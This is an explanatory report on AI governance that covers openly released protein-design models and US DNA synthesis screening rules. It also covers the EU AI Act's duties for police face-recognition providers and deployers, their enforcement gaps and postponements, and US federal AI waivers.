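Open release has led to much useful science. About one in five of the models that Epoch AI surveyed started from an existing model, and 58 of them built on ESM-2, an openly released family of protein models. If the groups behind those models had needed permission, some would probably have waited months and others would not have bothered. Open tools also let scientists find errors, compare methods and keep using a model after its developer stops supporting it.

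Most scientific journals and many funders insist on openness for such reasons, and several of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed had to negotiate with publishers over what they could withhold. Protein designers have also tried to set their own standards. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* supports safe and open research practices, and the institute held a summit on the subject in 2023.

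David Baker, who directs that institute and later shared a Nobel Prize for protein design, and the Harvard geneticist George Church would put the main safeguard on gene synthesis. Their 2024 paper, *Protein design meets biosecurity*, argues for collecting all synthetic gene sequences and synthesis data in repositories that investigators search only in an emergency. Scientists could then keep the full benefit of the design tools, and anyone who turned a harmful design into a real protein would leave a trace.

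That is a sensible default for most tools, but a record that investigators open after an outbreak does nothing to prevent it. There are also alternatives to openness for the few tools of high concern. Referees can examine a model under an agreement without it being made public, and *Science* accepted the IBBIS arrangement. Public funding does not always require full disclosure either. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes federal guidance that research data should be open in ways consistent with protecting sensitive data.

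### What American rules require

The US government has concentrated on the purchase of DNA. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal health-preparedness office, records that in April 2024 the White House made the use of suppliers that follow its screening framework a condition of federal life-science funding. A presidential order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace that framework. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

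Under the new policy, scientists with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesis machines, from certified suppliers. The supplier verifies the customer, screens the order with software that NIST has tested, reports flagged orders and keeps records for at least eight years. The machines must not run jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A scientist who violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

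These checks involve another organisation before a design becomes a real protein, even when the developer is the one misusing the tool. The eight-year records also partly fulfil Baker and Church's proposal. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Endy also doubts whether NIST will get the money for its new duties, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects much more work for institutions' biosafety officers.

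The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. As NTI points out, suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A later administration could also change the policy. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, address the gap, and NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law that binds every supplier. If the current Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

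Hopkins (2026) writes in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt the checks without a treaty if they want American customers, and also describes parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out Sentinel Bio's goal that more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers by 2030, while access stays cheap and easy for legitimate buyers. They also want disclosures to be vague enough that a bad actor can't tell which suppliers are lax. This is prudent, but it also makes it hard for the public to know which suppliers are lax.

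DNA screening would not have applied to MegaSyn's candidates, because chemists don't make them from DNA. Anderljung and Hazell note that export controls linked to the Chemical Weapons Convention do restrict prohibited chemicals and their ingredients.

The new policy also doesn't set rules for who may download a design tool. A RAND report from August 2026, covered in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), recommends protecting biological tools and datasets as well. Rules written for chatbots may not help, because they often apply only to models trained with enormous computing power. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* questions whether computing power is a good guide to how dangerous a biological tool is. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs for biology models are still about a hundred times smaller than those for frontier AI, so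 a threshold set for chatbots could miss all 13 red tools.

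## The EU AI Act: dividing duties between makers and users

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for the people who make an AI system and the people who use it. It came into force in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The Act bans a few practices, places detailed requirements on *high-risk* systems, and requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes. It places no requirements on other systems. The European Commission still quotes an estimate from the drafting stage that these make up 85% of AI systems.

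If a police force in an EU country buys a face matcher from a private company to identify suspects in security-camera footage, the company is the *provider* under the Act and the police force is the *deployer*. A provider is whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name.

The face matcher is high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. The list also covers software that helps decide who receives public benefits, so the Dutch childcare model would probably count. A licence-plate reader probably doesn't, because a plate is not a person's physical trait. Most of the duties below would therefore not apply to a European version of Flock. They also would not apply to most social media feeds, which the EU regulates mainly through the Digital Services Act.

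### What the seller must document

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the sale so that an authority can check the system. It covers the system's purpose, design, training data and test results. Article 13 requires the provider to give the force separate instructions for use that state what the system is for, how accurate it is, where it is likely to fail and how people should oversee it.

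The provider must also plan for *reasonably foreseeable misuse*. The Act defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour, whether or not the user knows the use is wrong. After the American licence-plate cases, a provider would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee an officer searching for his ex-wife. The Act leaves the remedy open, so one company might block any search without a valid case number while another might only add a warning to the manual.

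Article 12 requires the face matcher to keep a log of when each use began and ended, which database it searched, which images produced a match and who verified the result. This minimum doesn't include who ran the search or why. A separate EU directive on police data (2016/680) fills most of this gap by requiring logs that show why and when someone consulted personal data and, as far as possible, who it was. The recorded reason can still be uninformative, as when Norfolk's officers met a similar requirement by typing "cj".

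### What the police force must do

Most of the force's duties come from Article 26, and several have exceptions for the police.

| Duty | Article | Limit or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Use the system according to the provider's instructions | 26(1) | The duty is only as precise as the instructions |
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 26(2) | No minimum hours of training and no test |
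| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | 26(6) | Covers only logs under the force's control |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use | 27 | The force can refer to its existing data protection assessment |
| Register the use in an EU database | 49 | Police entries are not public |
| Request authorisation from a judge, or from an authority whose decisions a court can review, within 48 hours | 26(10) | Not needed for the initial identification of a suspect |
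| Have two people confirm an identification | 14(5) | National or EU law can exempt the police |
| Record each use in the police file and report on use every year | 26(10) | Authorities do not see sensitive operational data |

The exception to the authorisation rule covers much police use of facial recognition. Detectives must request authorisation if they already have a suspect and want to find him in a month of station footage. They don't need authorisation to put a name to a picture of an unknown robber, provided they rely on objective facts directly linked to the crime. This second kind of search led New York police to Trevis Williams. Sending every such search to a judge would be hard, since British forces alone run hundreds of thousands a year, but these searches can also pick out someone police had no earlier reason to suspect.

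Article 26 also forbids the police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely" on the system's output. That rule probably wouldn't have protected Williams either, because the detective also had the witness's choice from a photo line-up. The Act doesn't require the second piece of evidence to be independent of the match.

Article 14's two-person rule requires two competent people to verify a match separately before the police act on it, except where this is disproportionate for the police under national or EU law. Under the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that guide courts, the two may include the person operating the system, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The officer who ran the search could therefore be one of them. The article also does not prohibit the second person from seeing the first one's answer, which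 experiments suggest would make the second check much weaker.

Article 14 is also addressed to the provider, which must design the oversight measures. The police force must follow these measures mainly because it has to follow the provider's instructions. A private company therefore writes many of the rules that the police must obey, and it has a commercial reason not to make them burdensome.

### When the buyer becomes the provider

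Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a police force's press office has software that groups photographs of the same person, and detectives start using it to identify suspects. The force is now the provider of a high-risk system and must produce the technical documentation itself.

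The police force will need help from the company that wrote the software. A 2026 amendment spells out that the original provider must supply documentation, explain known failures and give technical access for testing. The company has none of these duties if it clearly specified beforehand that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. This exemption is fair to a firm that never wanted police customers, but it leaves the force unable to document the software properly, which should stop the project if anyone checks the documentation.

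An officer who uses the face matcher to identify a woman he saw in a bar has not changed the system, so Article 25 doesn't apply. But he has caused the force to breach its duty to follow the instructions. The force, as the deployer, would face the Act's penalties, and a prosecutor would have to charge the officer under some other law.

Some arrangements don't fit two roles. The Brussels think tank CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's roles. In New York, a fire marshal allegedly used an outside company's software to run a search on behalf of a police detective. Under the Act, the fire department would probably be the deployer, though the police made the arrest.

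### Banned practices and fines

Article 5 bans certain uses outright, including several that a public authority or employer might be tempted to try.

| Banned practice | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Scoring people by their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did | Ordinary checks for a specific lawful purpose remain legal |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone | Police may use AI to support an assessment based on facts linked to a crime |
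| Building a face database by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras | The ban is on building the database, so its effect on someone who only searches it is less clear |
| Inferring the emotions of workers or students | Medical and safety uses remain legal |
| Sorting people by their bodies to infer traits such as race, politics or sexual orientation | Police may label or filter lawfully acquired biometric data |
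| Live face recognition in public places for policing | Allowed for purposes such as finding abduction victims, with authorisation |
| Making sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | A deployer breaks the rule only if this is its purpose |

None of these bans covers a caseworker who looks up a neighbour, or a manager who lowers a fraud threshold to meet a savings target.

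The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to a guide by Agent Liability EU. For breaches of a deployer's duties under Article 26, Standard Intelligence gives a ceiling of €15 million or 3%. Article 99 lets each country decide how far to fine its own public bodies, so a police force could face no fine. The €15 million ceiling also doesn't cover the impact assessment required by Article 27, although countries can set their own penalties for skipping it.

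A large maximum fine deters only if someone is likely to impose it:

expected fine ≈ chance that an authority discovers the breach × fine it then imposes

If an authority discovers one improper search in a thousand, a fine of €15 million deters about as much as a guaranteed fine of €15,000. If national law exempts the police from fines, the expected fine is zero even if inspectors discover every improper search.

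### What applies now and what the omnibus postponed

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Bans in Article 5 | Since 2 February 2025, except the ban on sexual images, which took effect on 2 December 2026 |
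| Supporting staff knowledge of AI (Article 4) | Since 2 February 2025, but weaker since July 2026 |
| The provider's documentation, logs and instructions | 2 December 2027 |
| The force's duties in Articles 26 and 27 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were on the market before the high-risk rules apply | 2 August 2030 |

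The National Law Review confirms that the December 2027 date covers law enforcement. The date for registration is less clear, because the omnibus didn't postpone the part of the Act that requires it. But the omnibus did postpone the article that defines a high-risk system, so police forces will probably have nothing to register before December 2027.

Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI knowledge among their staff. They now only have to "take measures to support" that knowledge, and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The separate duty to assign trained people to oversee high-risk systems remains.

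The 2030 date could matter more than the 2027 one. According to the omnibus's recitals, the grace period covers every unit of a model once the provider has lawfully sold the first. If the company sells its face matcher to one customer in 2027, our force could apparently buy the same model in 2029 and have until August 2030 to comply. The grace period spares public bodies from replacing working systems immediately. But a significant design change ends it early, which gives the company a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that would reduce bias.

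Until these dates, a police force can run retrospective face searches without following any of the duties in Article 26. Data protection law, national police law and the bans in Article 5 still apply.

### How would an authority learn of a breach?

Even when the rules apply in full, an officer could use the face matcher to identify strangers he finds attractive. The national supervisor for police systems, usually the data protection authority, could find out in several ways, but most of them depend on his police force.

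The police force must tell the authority if using the system "in accordance with the instructions" may create a serious risk, but that wording doesn't cover use against the instructions. The force must also report a *serious incident*, which can include a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. But the Act defines this as an incident or malfunction of the AI system, and a force could argue that neither occurred if the system correctly identified a stranger. Reports under this paragraph of the Act exclude sensitive operational police data.

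An annual report might show an unusual number of searches, but the force can combine several uses of the system into one report, where fifty improper searches would be hard to notice among thousands. An inspector who asked for the police file on each search would have a better chance of finding them, because a stalker's search has no genuine file. The inspector would also need to check before the logs were deleted. The Braselton police chief's searches spanned about 13 months, so a log kept for only the six-month minimum would have covered less than half of that period.

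The officer's targets can complain to the authority under Article 85, but only if they know about the search. Deployers must generally tell people when a high-risk system is used to make decisions about them. For police systems, the 2016 directive applies instead, and it lets countries delay or withhold this information to protect an investigation. Colleagues are more likely to report the misuse, and Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

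The public can't use the EU register to find police systems, because Article 49 puts them in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Even there, a police force gives only its name and contact details, the person who submitted the entry, and a link to the provider's entry. It leaves out the impact assessment summaries that other public bodies must supply under Annex VIII. The provider omits the description of the system's data and logic. *Annex II*, a document published by the civil liberties group Statewatch, marks the fields that don't apply to police and border systems.

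Police have a reasonable case for hiding some details of a system, since criminals could exploit a known weakness. It is harder to see how criminals would exploit the fact that a force owns a facial recognition system or has assessed its effect on people's rights. New York's police publish their facial recognition policy and still run face searches.

A provider might also claim that its product is not high-risk because it only does a minor preparatory task. The Commission proposed to drop registration for such systems, but the law firm Freshfields reports that the proposal failed in negotiations. The provider must still register and name the exemption it relies on. Under the omnibus, it no longer has to summarise its reasons when registering, though a national authority can request the full assessment.

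Equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents. The omnibus now requires their requests under the Act to go through the supervisor, which must respond without undue delay and can demand the documents from the force. They can still ask the force directly where other laws give them that power. Their access under the Act therefore depends largely on whether the supervisor has enough staff.

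EU countries had until August 2025 to appoint their authorities, and the omnibus gives their "delayed establishment" as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) say the Act's approach arguably suits conventional AI, but they doubt it suits AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. One reason is that governments struggle to pay for the expertise needed to oversee agents. The same authorities will also have to inspect face-matching and benefit systems.

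If a supervisor has five inspectors for police systems and auditing one force takes two of them a month, it can complete about 30 audits a year. That might be enough for a small country with a single national force. It would be far too few to check individual searches, so the supervisor would have to rely on each force to sample its own logs.

### Armies and security services

Article 2 exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers private contractors as well as soldiers, so a European army could use a target-selection system like Lavender without any duty under the Act to document it, log its use or train reviewers.

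The Act exempts only systems used exclusively for purposes such as national security, so if an intelligence service lends its face matcher to the police for a burglary case, the Act applies to that use. But governments decide what counts as national security, and an exempt system doesn't appear even in the secret part of the register. A supervisor would probably learn of the loan only if a defendant's lawyer asked how the police had found their client.

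The exemption has practical reasons. National security remains the responsibility of each EU country, and few governments would have accepted a law that let product regulators inspect military intelligence. Parliaments and courts would have to supervise these systems instead, and the American and Israeli cases suggest that they often have trouble getting the records.

### Who is accountable for the reviewer's mistake

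The Act relies heavily on human oversight. Under Article 14, the reviewer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. If a wrong match still sends an innocent person to jail, the police force will be tempted to blame the reviewer who approved it.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the organisation and its technology, even if that person had little power to prevent the harm. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who rarely flew by hand at that height, lost control.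 Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had left them out of practice.

A face examiner can end up in a similar position. An examiner who has to clear 240 candidate lists in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each. The officers who reviewed Lavender's targets reportedly had even less time. The examiner may also have to justify every rejected match to a detective who wants a lead. Managers chose the threshold, the size of the gallery and the workload, and those choices roughly determined in advance how many errors would get through.

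The Act supports holding the organisation accountable, because it places the duties on the provider and the deployer, and requires the deployer to give reviewers authority and support as well as training. A police force that punishes examiners for slowing down investigations has arguably broken Article 26(2), regardless of what the examiners did. But the Act doesn't define how much time or authority is enough, so a force could satisfy an inspector with just a training certificate and a job description.

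Reviewers should still bear some responsibility. Some have the time and information to catch an error but don't look, and people who expect to answer for a check may take more care over it. An examiner can fairly be accountable for comparing the faces honestly and recording any doubts. The chief should answer for the threshold and the workload, and the provider for error rates it failed to disclose. Dividing responsibility this way requires the log to show how long each review took and how often examiners reject a match, because one reviewer who approves everything in ten seconds may be careless, but if every reviewer does so, the chief has designed a bad process.

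### American federal rules and their waivers

The United States has no equivalent law, but the White House budget office sets rules for federal agencies. Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, applies to *high-impact* AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test each system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the operators, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. An agency that could not meet these requirements by April 2026 was supposed to stop using the system.

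On paper, federal agencies therefore had to follow such rules 20 months before European police will. But the American rules are much easier to avoid. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system by finding in writing that the requirement would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office, and the agency must publish a summary. No outside regulator approves the waiver, and the memorandum provides no fines. National security systems are exempt, as in Europe, and the rules don't apply to city police departments such as Norfolk's.

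A waiver can be reasonable, for example when an agency needs a damage-mapping tool after an earthquake and has no time for full tests. The EU has a similar emergency rule in Article 46, which lets police start using a high-risk system before it has passed its checks if there is an imminent threat to life. They must request authorisation without undue delay, and if the supervisor refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results. The American waiver has no such outside check, but reporters and legislators can at least learn from its published summary which system to ask about.
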